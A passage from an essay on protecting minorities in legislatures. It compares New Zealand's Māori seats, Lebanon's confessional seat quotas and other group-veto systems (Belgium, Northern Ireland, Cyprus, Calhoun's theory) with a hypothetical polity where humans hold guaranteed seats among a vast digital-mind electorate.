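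In 1986 a Royal Commission, an official inquiry into the electoral system, recommended addressing the problem through mixed-member proportional representation (MMP). Under MMP, each voter has one vote for a local member and another for a party, and the party votes largely determine each party's share of seats in Parliament. A Māori vote would then be worth as much to a party as any other, wherever the voter lived, so parties would have reason to compete for it. The commission concluded that separate seats would no longer be justified. It also proposed letting Māori parties win seats with less than the 4 per cent of the vote that other parties would need.

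New Zealanders chose MMP in a 1993 referendum, but Parliament kept the Māori seats and let their number vary with enrolment for the first time. There were five at the first MMP election in 1996 and seven by 2002. Voters on the Māori roll now have a party vote, which every party seeks, and a local vote, which they share only with others on that roll. Humans could have both kinds of vote too, but their party vote would carry much less weight. In the example polity, a party that won every human vote would have 1 per cent of the total once there were 990 million digital voters.

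### What section 268 leaves out

New Zealand has no single written constitution that overrides ordinary law, but section 268 of the Electoral Act protects some electoral rules, including the method of voting and the division of the country into general electorates. Changing these rules requires the votes of three-quarters of all members of Parliament or a majority in a referendum. Section 268 does not protect section 45, which creates the Māori electorates.

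The 2022 bill that let Māori voters change rolls more freely also altered section 35, which covers general electorates and is on the protected list. That clause needed 90 of the 120 votes in Parliament, whereas a bill to abolish the Māori seats entirely would have needed only 61. To reach 90, the Labour government needed the support of the opposition National Party, and it agreed to the three-month freeze before elections to get it.

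The South Island's 16 seats, which are also a guaranteed number for a minority, do have this protection. But a fixed number gives little protection if the rest of the chamber can grow. The North Island went from 44 general electorates to 49 between 1996 and 2020, according to The Tally Room's *New Zealand's new electoral map*, so the South Island's share fell from 27 per cent to 25 per cent even though it kept all 16 seats.

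Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori have all supported protecting the Māori seats. A bill to do so passed its first vote in 2018 but failed in 2019, when New Zealand First, a nationalist party, withdrew its support. A Labour member's *Electoral (Equal Protection of Māori Seats) Amendment Bill* (2023) would have added section 45 and the definition of the Māori electoral population to the protected list. Without protection for the definition, a majority that could not change section 45 might still have reduced the number of seats by redefining the population. The bill has not become law.

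Section 268 would protect humans poorly even if a constitution copied it for their seats. With 100 of 300 members, humans could deny the digital majority the three-quarters vote it would need to abolish those seats. But the majority could hold a referendum instead, and 99 per cent of the voters would be digital.

### Promises to abolish the seats

Several parties have promised to end the Māori seats. National announced in 2008 that it would abolish them once the government had settled historic Māori claims. In 2014 National's prime minister, John Key, said he would not do it even if he had the votes, because there would be "hikois from hell" (protest marches). New Zealand First promised a binding referendum in 2017, then dropped the demand when it formed a government with Labour.

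Before the election of 7 November 2026, NZ First again promised a referendum on the seats. ACT, a smaller right-wing party, also opposes the seats, but its deputy leader asked in February why Parliament should not simply pass a law instead, according to Te Ao Māori News' *NZ First accused of race baiting for campaigning on referendum* (2026). Robert Peden, then New Zealand's chief electoral officer, had given Canadian legislators one reason in evidence recorded by openparliament.ca (2016): a simple majority can change anything outside section 268, but by tradition voters must confirm fundamental changes. By late November 2026, ACT's leader, David Seymour, was suggesting a binding referendum in November 2027.

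The election left that plan in doubt. National won 40 seats, ACT 13 and New Zealand First 12, leaving the governing parties with 65 of 130, one short of a majority. Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori won 58 between them, and Opportunity, a new centrist party, won the other seven. In early December there was still no new government, and so no government policy on the seats. According to Outlook India's *One Seat Short Of Power*, Opportunity has said its negotiations will be guided by upholding the framework of the Treaty of Waitangi, an 1840 agreement between the British Crown and Māori chiefs.

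The Māori seats helped produce the deadlock. Te Pāti Māori had urged its supporters to choose its candidates locally but give their party votes to Labour or the Greens. It won five Māori electorates, though its party vote entitled it to only one seat. Under MMP a party keeps any local seats it wins beyond its entitlement, and Parliament grows to fit this "overhang". Without those four extra seats, and with everything else unchanged, the governing parties' 65 seats would have been a majority in a Parliament of 126.

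ACT has blamed the Māori seats for the overhang and proposed abolishing them to fix it, according to RNZ's *ACT eyes referendum on abolishing Māori seats in coalition talks* (2026). But National won six of the ten overhang seats, so abolition would not solve the problem, and Seymour concedes that an underlying fault would remain.

### Why the seats have lasted

For most of the seats' history, the majority had little reason to remove them. Four members could seldom change a result, and scrapping their electorates would have taken some work, because there were no Māori electoral rolls until 1949. Labour won every Māori seat from 1943 to 1990, which might have tempted National to abolish them, but National could have lost more seats than it gained if those voters had moved into closely fought general electorates.

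Under MMP, parties have usually needed allies to govern, and this has protected the Māori seats more directly. National took office in 2008 with the support of the Māori Party, which then held five of the seven Māori seats. Labour needed New Zealand First in 2017, which might have endangered the seats, but Labour would not accept a referendum on them and New Zealand First wanted to govern. In December 2026 a forum representing 94 tribal organisations urged Labour, New Zealand First, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori to form a government together. The four parties would have 70 seats in Parliament, but Labour's leader said his party still ruled out working with New Zealand First.

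Māori also have a claim that does not depend on the parties' needs. In 1994 the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates alleged breaches of the Treaty, found that the Crown had a duty to protect Māori political representation. Te Pāti Māori goes further, arguing that abolishing the seats would leave the Crown with no authority to govern. These arguments make abolition look like breaking a founding agreement, but Parliament could still legislate for it. The tribunal is also vulnerable, since New Zealand First wants to abolish it within 100 days of taking office and ACT wants to end its power to review current policy, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Where the parties stand on Māori policy as post-election talks loom* (2026).

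Protest makes the seats harder to remove, as Key recognised. It can also increase their number, because more enrolment on the Māori roll leads to more seats at the next count. Enrolment on that roll rose noticeably after a large march in defence of the Treaty in late 2024.

Much of this would not apply to a legislature with a united digital majority, which would need no human allies to govern. A large block of human seats would also be more tempting to abolish than four seats that rarely mattered. ACT and New Zealand First opposed the Māori seats well before the 2026 election, but the overhang gave ACT a new argument for abolishing them. The seats have had little power for most of their history, so their long survival may be weak evidence of how safe a more powerful guarantee would be. A founding agreement might still help humans, especially if some digital minds felt bound by it.

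### Do Māori still need them?

Critics argue that the seats have outlived their purpose. The New Zealand Business Roundtable (2008), a business lobby group, published an essay that called them a temporary expedient and a discriminatory privilege. The strongest evidence for this view is the number of Māori who now win other seats. By 1993, only six Māori had entered Parliament through general electorates. In February 2026, The Spinoff counted 33 members of Māori descent, about 27 per cent of Parliament and well above the Māori share of the population. At most seven of them held Māori seats.

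Supporters reply that those other members answer mainly to non-Māori voters. Winston Peters, who leads New Zealand First, was one of the six and is now campaigning for a referendum on the seats. A Māori-roll member who did the same would face an electorate made up entirely of people who chose that roll. In 2004 Tariana Turia, who held a Māori seat for Labour, left the party over a law on ownership of the foreshore and seabed. She won her seat again that year as leader of the new Māori Party. On a general roll, she might not have had enough supporters in one place to win.

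The same distinction would matter for humans. Digital voters might elect dozens of humans to the first house because they liked the candidates' policies. Those members could vote to cut the stipend without losing many votes, since most of their voters would be digital. The number of human members could therefore look reassuring even if human interests were poorly protected.

Māori voters' choice of roll also gives a regular measure of demand for separate seats. Just over half of enrolled Māori choose the Māori roll, so the seats have wide support among Māori, but nearly half prefer to vote with everyone else. The choice is a fair test because neither roll gives a voter much extra weight. The same test would fail if humans had 100 guaranteed seats and there were 990 million digital voters. A vote on the human roll would count about fifty times as much as a digital one, and hardly anyone would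 give that up, whatever they thought of separate seats.

### Where the comparison fails

Māori were in New Zealand first and became a minority through colonisation, during which they also lost most of their land. Their case for separate seats rests partly on that history and on the Treaty of Waitangi. Humans would also have been there first, but they would have written the constitution, controlled the government and quite possibly created the digital minds. Digital minds could argue that they had conquered nobody and that humans were the ones who should account for how they had used power.

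The Māori seats also do not give Māori more members than their numbers on the roll justify. Each one covers about 6 per cent more people than a South Island general electorate. Non-Māori New Zealanders have somewhat reluctantly tolerated a separate roll, but nobody has asked them to accept a Māori vote counting for many times as much as their own.

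## A fixed ratio while the population changes: Lebanon's parliament

Lebanon reserves every seat in its parliament for a particular religious community. Half of the seats belong to Christians, who are now probably about a third of the country's citizens. Only a member of the right community may stand for a seat, but voters of every religion in the district choose the winner, so a community can keep all its seats and still have little say in who fills them. New Zealand does the reverse with its Māori seats, restricting who may vote but letting anyone stand.

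### How the seats are divided

Parliament has 128 members from 15 districts, and the electoral law assigns each seat to both a district and a community. Zahle, in the Bekaa valley, has seven seats, two for Greek Catholics and one each for Maronites (the largest Christian community), Greek Orthodox, Armenian Orthodox, Sunnis and Shias. A Sunni candidate in Zahle can compete only for the Sunni seat.

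The table compares the last parliament elected before the 1975–90 civil war with the current one. The law counts Druze and Alawites as Muslims when allocating seats.

| Community | Seats in 1972 | Seats now |
|---|---|---|
| Maronite | 30 | 34 |
| Greek Orthodox | 11 | 14 |
| Greek Catholic | 6 | 8 |
| Armenian Orthodox | 4 | 5 |
| Three smaller Christian groups, including Armenian Catholics and Protestants (one seat each) | 3 | 3 |
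| **All Christians** | **54** | **64** |
| Sunni | 20 | 27 |
| Shia | 19 | 27 |
| Druze | 6 | 8 |
| Alawite | 0 | 2 |
| **All Muslims** | **45** | **64** |

Lebanese citizens vote where the state has registered their family, often an ancestral village, so people can't change a district's electorate just by moving house. Digital minds have no ancestral village, and if the law registered them where they first ran, their manufacturers could choose which districts gained voters.

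### From six to five to an even split

In Lebanon's last census, held in 1932 under French rule, Christians were slightly more than half of the resident population. In 1943, as the country became independent, Maronite and Sunni leaders made an unwritten agreement, the National Pact, to share out the highest offices. By custom, the president is still a Maronite, the prime minister a Sunni and the speaker of parliament a Shia. They also agreed that parliament would have six Christians for every five Muslims, so its size was always a multiple of eleven until the civil war.

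This ratio gave Christians 54.5 per cent of the seats, a little more than their share of residents. Muslims had a higher birth rate and Christians were more likely to emigrate, so by the 1960s Muslims were almost certainly the majority. Christian politicians refused to change the ratio, and no government held a new census, which might have forced them to.

Members of the parliament elected in 1972, which was still sitting, met in the Saudi city of Taif and negotiated an end to the war. *The Taif Agreement* (1989) divided the seats equally between Christians and Muslims and increased the total to 108. Christians already had 54 of the 99 seats, so all nine new seats could go to Muslims. Christians lost their majority, but adding seats probably made the change easier for sitting members to accept. A later law raised the total to 128 and kept the equal split.

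An equal split is also easier to defend than six to five when the population is changing, because it doesn't depend on a count. The old ratio implied that Christians were the larger group, which a census could have disproved. Humans would have a similar reason to present 100 of 300 seats as a permanent guarantee, since any ratio based on the population would soon be out of date.

### A population nobody counts

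Estimates of the population's current religious makeup vary. Private research firms have in recent years put Christians at roughly 30 to 35 per cent of citizens, Sunnis and Shias at around 30 per cent each, and Druze at about 5 per cent. The electoral roll lists each voter's religious community, and a little over a third of those on it are Christian. But the roll excludes anyone under 21 and includes many people who have emigrated, so it is only a rough guide to who lives in Lebanon.

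If Christians are 35 per cent of voters, the malapportionment index is 0.15, less than half the 0.32 for humans who hold 100 of 300 seats and make up 1 per cent of the population. Each Muslim seat has nearly twice as many Muslim voters as each Christian seat has Christian voters. But a Christian's vote doesn't count twice as much as a Muslim's, because neighbours of different religions have the same ballot and help to fill the same seats.

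The roll shows that Lebanon has much of the information a census would provide, but it lacks an official total that would oblige politicians to respond. In a legislature shared with digital minds, humans might be tempted to avoid counting the digital population to escape the same obligation. Avoiding a count would help them little if everyone could estimate the number from the electricity supply, and it would leave officials planning for a population they hadn't measured.

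### How the majority can choose the minority's member

Lebanon uses a common roll, a single list of voters who all help fill every seat in their district. Until 2017, a voter could pick as many candidates as the district had seats, within each community's quota. If a community had one seat, its candidate with the most votes won, whichever communities those votes came from.

Suppose a district has 40,000 Shia and 10,000 Maronite voters, with two Shia seats and one Maronite seat. Two Maronites, A and B, compete for the Maronite seat.

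| Candidate | Maronite votes | Shia votes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 8,000 | 17,000 |
| B | 1,000 | 32,000 | 33,000 |

B wins the seat although nine in ten Maronites voted for A. If every Maronite had voted for A, A would still have needed more than 15,000 Shia votes, or 37.5 per cent of them. In general, if a minority is a fraction m of the voters and all of it supports one of two candidates, that candidate needs more than (½ − m)/(1 − m) of the majority's votes.

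For humans in the example polity, this share is 44 per cent when they are a tenth of the electorate and 49.5 per cent when they are a hundredth. Even if all humans voted the same way, they could decide who won a human seat only if digital voters were almost evenly split. The 100 members would all be human, but they would need digital voters' support to keep their seats.

A boycott doesn't help either. Many Christians refused to vote in the 1992 election, the first after the war, partly because Syria had troops in the country and great influence over its politics. Candidates still took the Christian seats, some with very few votes.

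The common roll has an advantage in mixed districts. Aley-Chouf, in the mountains near Beirut, has five Maronite seats, four Druze, two Sunni, one Greek Orthodox and one Greek Catholic. A candidate there may need votes from several communities, and so has a reason not to insult any of them. In an electorate that was 99 per cent digital, human candidates would have little reason to avoid insulting human voters, since they could win easily without their votes.

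### Letting each community elect its own

Many Christians complained that Muslim voters were choosing a large number of Christian members. In response, a group of Orthodox politicians promoted a proposal that became known as the "Orthodox" law. According to L'Orient Today, the proposal, first introduced in 2013, would have made Lebanon a single electoral district in which voters could choose only candidates from their own community. Parliamentary committees approved it that year, but the full parliament never passed it.

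Under the proposal, A would have won the Maronite seat in the district above by 9,000 votes to 1,000. But Christians, with about 35 per cent of the voters, would have elected half the members by themselves, so a Christian vote would have counted for nearly twice as much as a Muslim one. The same inequality exists under the common roll, where it is harder to see.

Opponents also feared that candidates who needed no votes from other communities would have less reason to compromise. Hard-line Sunni and Shia candidates could each win votes in their own community by attacking the other. Human candidates on a separate roll might compete to be toughest on digital minds. But if humans were 1 per cent of the electorate, they would probably have to accept that risk to have any real say in who represented them.

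### What the 2017 law changed

Parliament adopted proportional representation in 2017. Voters now choose one list, which usually includes candidates from several communities, and may give a preferential vote to one candidate on it. The count has three main steps.

1. Officials divide the votes cast by the number of seats to get a quotient. They exclude any list with fewer votes than this.
2. They share the seats among the remaining lists in proportion to their votes.
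3. They rank the candidates from those lists by their share of preferential votes and fill the seats from the top down. They skip a candidate if the community's seats or the list's seats are already full.

Under the preferential vote, a majority gives up more to choose a minority's member. Under the old law, a Shia voter could pick a Maronite and still vote for every Shia seat. Now a Shia voter who gives the preferential vote to a Maronite cannot also give it to a Shia candidate.

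Lists also let a sizeable minority win seats without the majority's approval. Suppose a district has 80,000 Shia voters, 20,000 Maronite voters, eight Shia seats and two Maronite seats, so the quotient is 10,000 votes per seat. If all the Maronites vote for one list and all the Shias for another, the Maronites' list wins two seats. Its two Maronite candidates take both Maronite seats if they rank high enough in preferential votes.

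But suppose 12,000 Shia voters give their preferential votes to a Maronite on their own list, while the Maronites split theirs evenly. That candidate comes first in the ranking and takes one of the two Maronite seats. The Maronites' list is still entitled to two seats, so its second has to go to a Shia candidate on that list, who might have almost no preferential votes. In the actual 2018 election, a candidate won Zahle's Armenian Orthodox seat with 77 preferential votes.

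A list needs a larger share of the vote to avoid exclusion in a smaller district. The threshold is a fifth in the smallest district, which has five seats, and about 8 per cent in the largest, which has 13. If the example polity used this system with all 300 seats in one national district, a list supported by every human would win only 3 seats once humans were 1 per cent of voters. At least 97 of the 100 human seats would then go to humans on lists that digital voters had chosen.

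*Lebanon's 2026 elections* (Andraos, 2025), a television news report, finds that Christian representation has improved significantly under the 2017 law. Party leaders disagree about the law, according to L'Orient Today's *Berri and Geagea divided on 2026 electoral reform*. Samir Geagea, who leads the Lebanese Forces, a large Christian party, considers it "excellent". Nabih Berri, the Shia speaker of parliament, calls it "a caricature law" and wants a single national district.

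The law also planned six extra seats for Lebanese citizens abroad, one each for Maronites, Orthodox, Catholics, Sunnis, Shias and Druze. International IDEA's *Lebanon* (2025) reports that nobody set up this overseas district, and that the government proposed suspending it so that emigrants could vote for all 128 ordinary seats. Under a common roll, letting emigrants vote for the ordinary seats affects who wins each community's reserved seats, but not how many it has. Registering digital voters in districts with seats reserved for humans would have the same effect on a much larger scale.

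### Did the ratio cause the civil war?

Muslim resentment of the six-to-five ratio was one cause of the war that began in 1975. Opponents of the government wanted to end the religious division of seats. Because there was no agreed way to revise the ratio, every proposed change threatened the whole settlement.

The war had other causes, which may have mattered more. Palestinian armed groups were fighting Israel from Lebanese territory, and Lebanese parties disagreed violently about whether to support them. Many people in the south and the east were poor while Beirut prospered. Syria and Israel sent in troops during the war.

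The timing of the compromise also suggests that seats weren't the main obstacle to peace. In February 1976, ten months into the war, President Suleiman Frangieh announced a Syrian-backed plan to divide parliament equally between Christians and Muslims. Taif later adopted the same division, but the fighting continued until 1990. An equal split might have achieved more in the 1960s, before militias armed themselves and foreign governments chose sides.

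As in Lebanon, a fixed guarantee for humans could become harder to defend each year. If the digital population increases elevenfold while human seats stay fixed, digital voters who once accepted the guarantee may come to see it as unjust. A scheduled review could give them a lawful way to seek changes, but it would also give them regular opportunities to weaken the guarantee.

### Protection and paralysis

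Supporters of Lebanon's system argue that it has stopped any one community from ruling the others. A party that wants to govern needs allies from other religions, and even a small community such as the Druze has members of parliament whose support may be worth seeking. Since the war, Lebanon has held competitive elections and avoided another war of that scale between its communities. This isn't all due to power-sharing, because Syrian troops stayed until 2005 and Syria settled many disputes between Lebanese politicians.

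Critics reply that the system makes religion the main route to power. A Sunni can't become president, and voters who don't care about religion still have to choose among candidates the law sorts by religion. Party leaders can present themselves as their community's protectors and hand out public jobs to supporters. In 2019, as the economy collapsed, huge crowds from many communities demanded an end to this arrangement, but most established parties survived the next election.

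The system has also left the country without a president, for 29 months from May 2014 and for 26 months from October 2022. Parliament elects the president, and by established practice two-thirds of its members, or 86 of 128, must be present. Any 43 members can therefore prevent an election by staying away. The ratio of seats didn't cause these vacancies by itself, since the boycotters came from several communities and got their veto from the attendance rule.

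Parliament has also repeatedly postponed its own elections. Kayssi (2026) notes in *An Extension Under Fire* that the members elected in 1972 stayed in office throughout the civil war, and those elected in 2009 stayed until 2018. The most recent postponement came on 9 March 2026, during a war between Israel and Hezbollah, the Shia party and armed group. Parliament voted 76 to 41, with four abstentions, to move that May's election to 2028.

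Nobody at the session argued that the election could go ahead on time. The main Christian parties wanted a much shorter delay, but Berri put only the two-year extension to a vote. As Kayssi explains, many members worried that the balance between communities would be upset if parliament's term ended and the government then fell. The Maronite president would be the only leader with full powers, while the Shia speaker's post would be vacant and the Sunni prime minister would be a caretaker.

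The vote also shows that half the seats can guarantee little to a divided community. Muslims hold 64 seats, so at least 12 of the 76 votes in favour must have come from Christian members. The three largest Christian parties and their allies have only about 37 members. If all the Christian members had opposed the extension, it couldn't have passed.

Opponents then appealed to the Constitutional Council, which reviews laws. According to International IDEA's *Lebanon* (2026), the council unanimously rejected the appeals on 7 April but stressed that the extension should be shorter if conditions allowed. Libnanews' *Prolonger le Parlement jusqu'en 2030 ?* (2026) describes talk in October of another extension, to 2030, though there was no decision or established political agreement. Lebanon has no working second chamber to block such a measure, whereas in Britain the House of Lords could have vetoed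 it outright.

### The senate that Taif promised

*The Taif Agreement* treats the division of seats as temporary. It makes abolishing "political sectarianism" a national objective and calls for a council, headed by the president, to propose how to do it in stages. Parliament would pass an election law without religious quotas. After the first election under that law, a senate representing the country's "spiritual families" would be formed, with powers only over "crucial issues". The agreement sets no deadline, and none of this has happened.

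Lebanon had a senate once before, under its 1926 constitution, but abolished it the following year. Annahar's *Lebanon’s unimplemented Senate* (2026) describes the new one as a way to move the religious quotas out of the main house, so that voters could choose that house's members freely. The senate would deal with matters such as the constitution, electoral laws, foreign relations and defence. Druze and Orthodox politicians have both claimed the senate presidency for their communities, and the constitution doesn't assign it to either.

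Several politicians have drafted versions of the plan. Ali Hassan Khalil, a close ally of Berri, proposed a senate of 46 members, with equal numbers of Christians and Muslims, alongside a main house with no quotas. Neemat Frem's *Frem Presents a Modern Reform Law Proposal for Electing Parliament and Senate Members* would have each community elect its own senators, much as the "Orthodox" law proposed for parliament. Members of the main house would represent small districts, without religious quotas. The equivalent for humans would be to give up reserved seats in the main house in return for a chamber that only humans elect.

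The value of such an exchange depends on the new chamber's powers. Half the seats in a senate that could only give advice would be a poor substitute for half the seats in parliament. In L'Orient Today's *What you need to know about MP Ali Hassan Khalil's electoral and senate proposals*, Ziad Baroud, a former interior minister, says that the senate's powers need defining as well as its voting system.

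The missing census makes the risk harder to judge. Suppose the main house had no quotas and everyone voted for a party from their own side of the Christian–Muslim divide. If Christians were 35 per cent of voters, they would win about 45 of the 128 seats, enough to block a constitutional amendment, which needs 86 votes. If they were 32 per cent, they would win about 41, two short of the 43 needed to block one. A community in that position might reasonably refuse to give up its quota until it knew exactly what the senate could block.

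Taif's order of events adds to the danger because voters would elect the new main house before the senate existed. A majority in that house could then delay the senate or give it weak powers. Humans who agreed to give up their guaranteed seats in exchange for a human-only chamber would do better to insist that the chamber be sitting, with its powers in the constitution, before the seats disappeared.

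In October 2026 a parliamentary subcommittee returned to the electoral law, with proposals for a senate on its agenda (Naharnet, *Bou Saab after electoral law session*, 2026). The Lebanese Forces party wanted an early election under the existing law. Its deputy leader, George Adwan, refused to discuss a new law until the dispute over Hezbollah's weapons was settled, because he thought the future political system depended on it.

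## Group vetoes and concurrent majorities

Christians hold half the seats in Lebanon's parliament, yet in March 2026 it postponed an election with the votes of perhaps as few as 12 of its 64 Christian members. A concurrent majority rule would prevent this by requiring a measure to win a majority within each named group as well as in the whole assembly. The number of seats a group holds then matters much less. If humans in the example polity held only 3 of the 300 seats, any two of them could stop a bill that the other 298 members supported.

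### Calhoun and the defence of slavery

The best-known advocate of the idea is John C. Calhoun, a South Carolina senator and former US vice-president who died in 1850. He argued that even if everyone pays taxes at the same rate, the government spends the money unevenly, so some people gain more than they pay and others lose. A stable majority can stay on the winning side indefinitely. Calhoun doubted that a written constitution would restrain it, because the majority would control how officials read the text. He wanted each major interest to have a veto, which he called a "negative". *John C. Calhoun* (Rice, 1991) quotes a passage in which he would require every such interest to consent "to put or to keep the government in action".

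Calhoun expected group vetoes to make politics friendlier. If no side could plunder the others, leaders would have to look for proposals everyone could accept. He answered the worry about deadlock by pointing to juries, which usually reach a unanimous verdict because they are required to.

Calhoun's theory consistently defended the slaveholding states, as the Bill of Rights Institute's *Is the Concurrent Majority Theory Faithful to the Ideals of the Constitution?* acknowledges. Those states were becoming a minority in the union, and he feared how the free states would use their greater numbers. According to *Calhoun versus Madison*, his two treatises, published in 1851, strengthened Southern leaders' convictions in the decade before the Civil War. Enslaved people had no veto of their own, although they made up more than half of South Carolina's population in 1850.

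A group can use a veto to protect its power over others just as effectively as to protect itself. Humans in the example polity could use one to keep their homes, but also to block a law against deleting digital minds without the minds' consent.

Critics also ask which groups should qualify for a veto. If the South deserved a veto against the rest of the union, poor white Southerners might have deserved one against the planters. Every extra veto makes laws harder to pass, and whoever chooses the groups that get one also decides which groups get no protection.

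The comparison with juries is also weak, because jurors have a reason to agree (they want to go home), whereas a group that likes the existing law loses nothing by refusing to change it. Darwinian Conservatism (2014), a political philosophy blog, argues that some conflicts of interest are tragic and that no constitutional form can resolve them perfectly. Slavery was one such conflict, and the United States ended it through war.

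### Lijphart's vetoes and Horowitz's incentives

The modern version of this argument is between the political scientists Arend Lijphart and Donald Horowitz. In *Democracy in Plural Societies* (1977), Lijphart recommended minority vetoes for deeply divided countries, along with coalition governments of all the main groups, proportional shares of seats and public jobs, and self-rule for each group in its own affairs. He recognised that vetoes could paralyse a government. But he expected groups to use them sparingly, because a group that blocks too much invites retaliation, and one that knows it can block a dangerous bill may feel safe enough to compromise on the rest.

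Horowitz thinks group vetoes give leaders the wrong incentives. A politician who needs votes from only one group can easily lose them to a rival who promises to concede less, and a veto lets either of them keep that promise. He also doubts that majorities will often agree to such vetoes. He prefers election rules that make candidates seek support outside their own group. Under Nigeria's 1979 constitution, for example, a winning presidential candidate needed at least a quarter of the vote in at least two-thirds of the states, so nobody could win with support from only one region.

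Most such incentives would be too weak to help humans once they were 1 per cent of the electorate, because digital parties would need their votes only in very close races. A version of the Nigerian rule could do better. If the head of government had to win a quarter of the human vote as well as a national majority, a candidate would need about 2.5 million human votes, however many digital voters there were. Hard-line human leaders could block every candidate only if they controlled more than three-quarters of the human vote. But the winner could ignore humans until the next election, while a veto would protect them between elections. A constitution could include both.

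### Belgium: special laws and an alarm bell

Dutch speakers are a majority in Belgium, and French speakers are most of the rest. Each of the 150 members of the lower house belongs to one of two language groups. Laws on the most sensitive subjects, such as the boundaries of the language regions and the powers of regional governments, need a special majority. Under Article 4 of the constitution, reproduced in Constitute Project's *Belgium 1831 (rev. 2025)* (2025), most members of each language group must be present in each house, and a majority of the votes cast in each group must be in favor. The combined yes votes must also make up at least two-thirds of all votes cast.

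If the example polity gave humans 100 of its 300 seats and every member voted, a special law would need at least 51 human votes, 101 digital votes and 200 votes in total. Human members could also block such a law by staying away, because of the attendance rule.

A weaker safeguard, the "alarm bell" in Article 54, covers most other bills but not budgets. Three-quarters of a language group's members can sign a motion declaring that a bill would seriously damage relations between the communities. The house then suspends the bill for up to 30 days while the cabinet looks for a solution. The cabinet has equal numbers of Dutch-speaking and French-speaking ministers, leaving aside the prime minister, so neither side can simply outvote the other. Afterwards the house can still pass the bill by an ordinary majority, and the same group can't use the procedure again on that bill.

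International Constitutional Law, an online collection of constitutions, describes the alarm bell as mainly a protection for French speakers. They seem to have used it only twice in the national parliament, in 1985 and 2010. The second time, Flemish parties wanted to split an electoral district that joined Brussels to some of its Flemish suburbs (Wasaweb, *Belgium Alarm bell sounded*, 2010). The government had already resigned over the dispute, and an election followed. The parties took until December 2011 to form a new government, and in 2012 they split the district by agreement. French speakers in six suburbs kept the right to vote for Brussels candidates. The alarm bell helped to delay the split until French speakers could negotiate these terms.

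Belgium's two language groups have never agreed on who counts as a minority, and Veny and Warnez (2014) give this as the reason Belgium has not ratified Europe's convention on national minorities. The group vetoes don't require an answer to that question because both groups have them. A human veto might likewise be easier to defend if digital minds had the same one.

### Northern Ireland: the petition of concern

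The 1998 agreement that largely ended three decades of violence in Northern Ireland created an Assembly shared between unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland. Members register as unionist, nationalist or other. Some decisions always need "cross-community support", and a petition of concern from 30 members can require it for nearly any other vote. A measure can win this support in two ways:

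- More than half of the members voting support it, including more than half of the unionists and more than half of the nationalists.
- At least 60 per cent of the members voting support it, including at least 40 per cent of the unionists and 40 per cent of the nationalists.

If the example polity copied this test, a bill backed by all 200 digital members would need only 40 human votes to pass, so humans would need 61 of their 100 members to block it. Members registered as "other" count only towards the overall total, so their votes carry less weight than those of members who accept a label.

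According to The Detail's *Stormont's petition of concern used 115 times in five years*, members presented 115 successful petitions of concern between 2011 and 2016, against 31 bills and motions. The Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) then held 38 of the Assembly's 108 seats, enough to petition without help. Its members signed 86 petitions, 82 of them without any other party. In November 2015 the Assembly voted 53 to 52 for same-sex marriage, but a DUP petition blocked the change. Petitions also prevented any punishment in three of the five misconduct cases that the Assembly's standards commissioner had upheld since September 2012.

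The total number of petitions makes the veto look more obstructive than it was, because many petitions targeted separate amendments to the same bill. Alex Schwartz, a law lecturer interviewed by The Detail, calculated in 2014 that the Assembly had passed 86 laws since 2007, only 15 fewer than the Scottish Parliament, which has no such veto. He thought how the veto was used was a bigger problem than how often. The 1998 agreement provided for a committee to check disputed proposals against equality and human rights standards, but a witness told a UK parliamentary committee that no petition had ever led to such a check, according to the record published by Parallel Parliament (2021).

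The UK Parliament ended some of the deadlocks. Nationalist parties had used petitions to block welfare cuts, and Parliament legislated on welfare in 2015 after a deal between the largest parties. In 2019, while the Assembly was suspended, Parliament voted to legalise same-sex marriage in Northern Ireland.

The *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Act 2022* narrowed the veto. The 30 signatures must now come from at least two parties, with members elected as independents counting separately. A vote must wait 14 days, and 30 members must then confirm the petition. Members can no longer use petitions to block misconduct penalties or the vote on a bill's general principles.

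By then the DUP was too small to petition alone, but in January 2026 unionist parties combined to petition against a motion to seek observer status at the European Parliament. In The Independent's *Unionists unite to force cross-community vote on bid for EU ‘observer status’*, the DUP's leader said such an issue should not pass on "a one-sided majority", while Sinn Féin, the largest nationalist party, called the petition a misuse of minority protection. The parties had agreed in 2020 not to use petitions against motions without legal effect, but *O'Toole* (2026), a statement from the SDLP, another nationalist party, complains that the Assembly had not yet adopted the procedures to apply this reform.

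Two more petitions followed that year. In June, unionists blocked an amendment to raise the minimum age of criminal responsibility from 10 to 14, according to Head Topics' *Unionist Veto Blocks Plan to Raise Minimum Age of Criminal Responsibility*. On 24 November, 43 of the 73 members present supported a bill on Irish-language schooling, but it failed without unionist support, as Tuairisc.ie's *Bille Gaelscolaíochta Shinn Féin caite i dtraipisí i ndiaidh vóta i Stormont* reports.

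The same month, an Assembly committee proposed the missing procedures, including a rule to stop members from using several petitions to create consecutive 14-day delays. The Northern Ireland Assembly's *Assembly Committee on Procedures Brings Forward New Procedures on Petitions of Concern* notes that the new rules need cross-community support, so either side can block them.

Unionists held a majority of seats in the Northern Ireland Assembly in 1998, when the veto began, and have held fewer than half since 2017. A group that accepts mutual vetoes while it is larger may need them later. Humans would be in roughly that position if they wrote a constitution before digital minds outnumbered them.

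### Cyprus: how separate majorities broke down

Cyprus became independent from Britain in 1960 with a Greek Cypriot majority and a Turkish Cypriot minority. Country Studies' *1960 Constitution* explains that voters on separate rolls elected 35 Greek Cypriots and 15 Turkish Cypriots to a 50-seat house, although a split proportional to population would have been 40 and 10. Most bills needed an ordinary majority. But laws on taxes, elections or the separate Greek and Turkish town councils needed a majority of each community's members who voted, so 8 Turkish Cypriots could block a tax that the other 42 members supported. The vice-president, always a Turkish Cypriot, could also veto decisions on foreign affairs, defence and security. Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the settlement.

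In 1961 the Turkish Cypriot members voted against extending the temporary tax laws left over from British rule, and later against a new income tax bill. According to the Cyprus House of Representatives' *Historical review*, this left the country without the relevant legislation for four years. Each community also had its own elected chamber with some power to tax, and by 1963 three income tax systems existed side by side. In a document copied in Antifon's *point 5 of november 30 1963 proposal* (2011), the Greek Cypriot president, Archbishop Makarios, blamed the three systems for slow assessments and widespread evasion.

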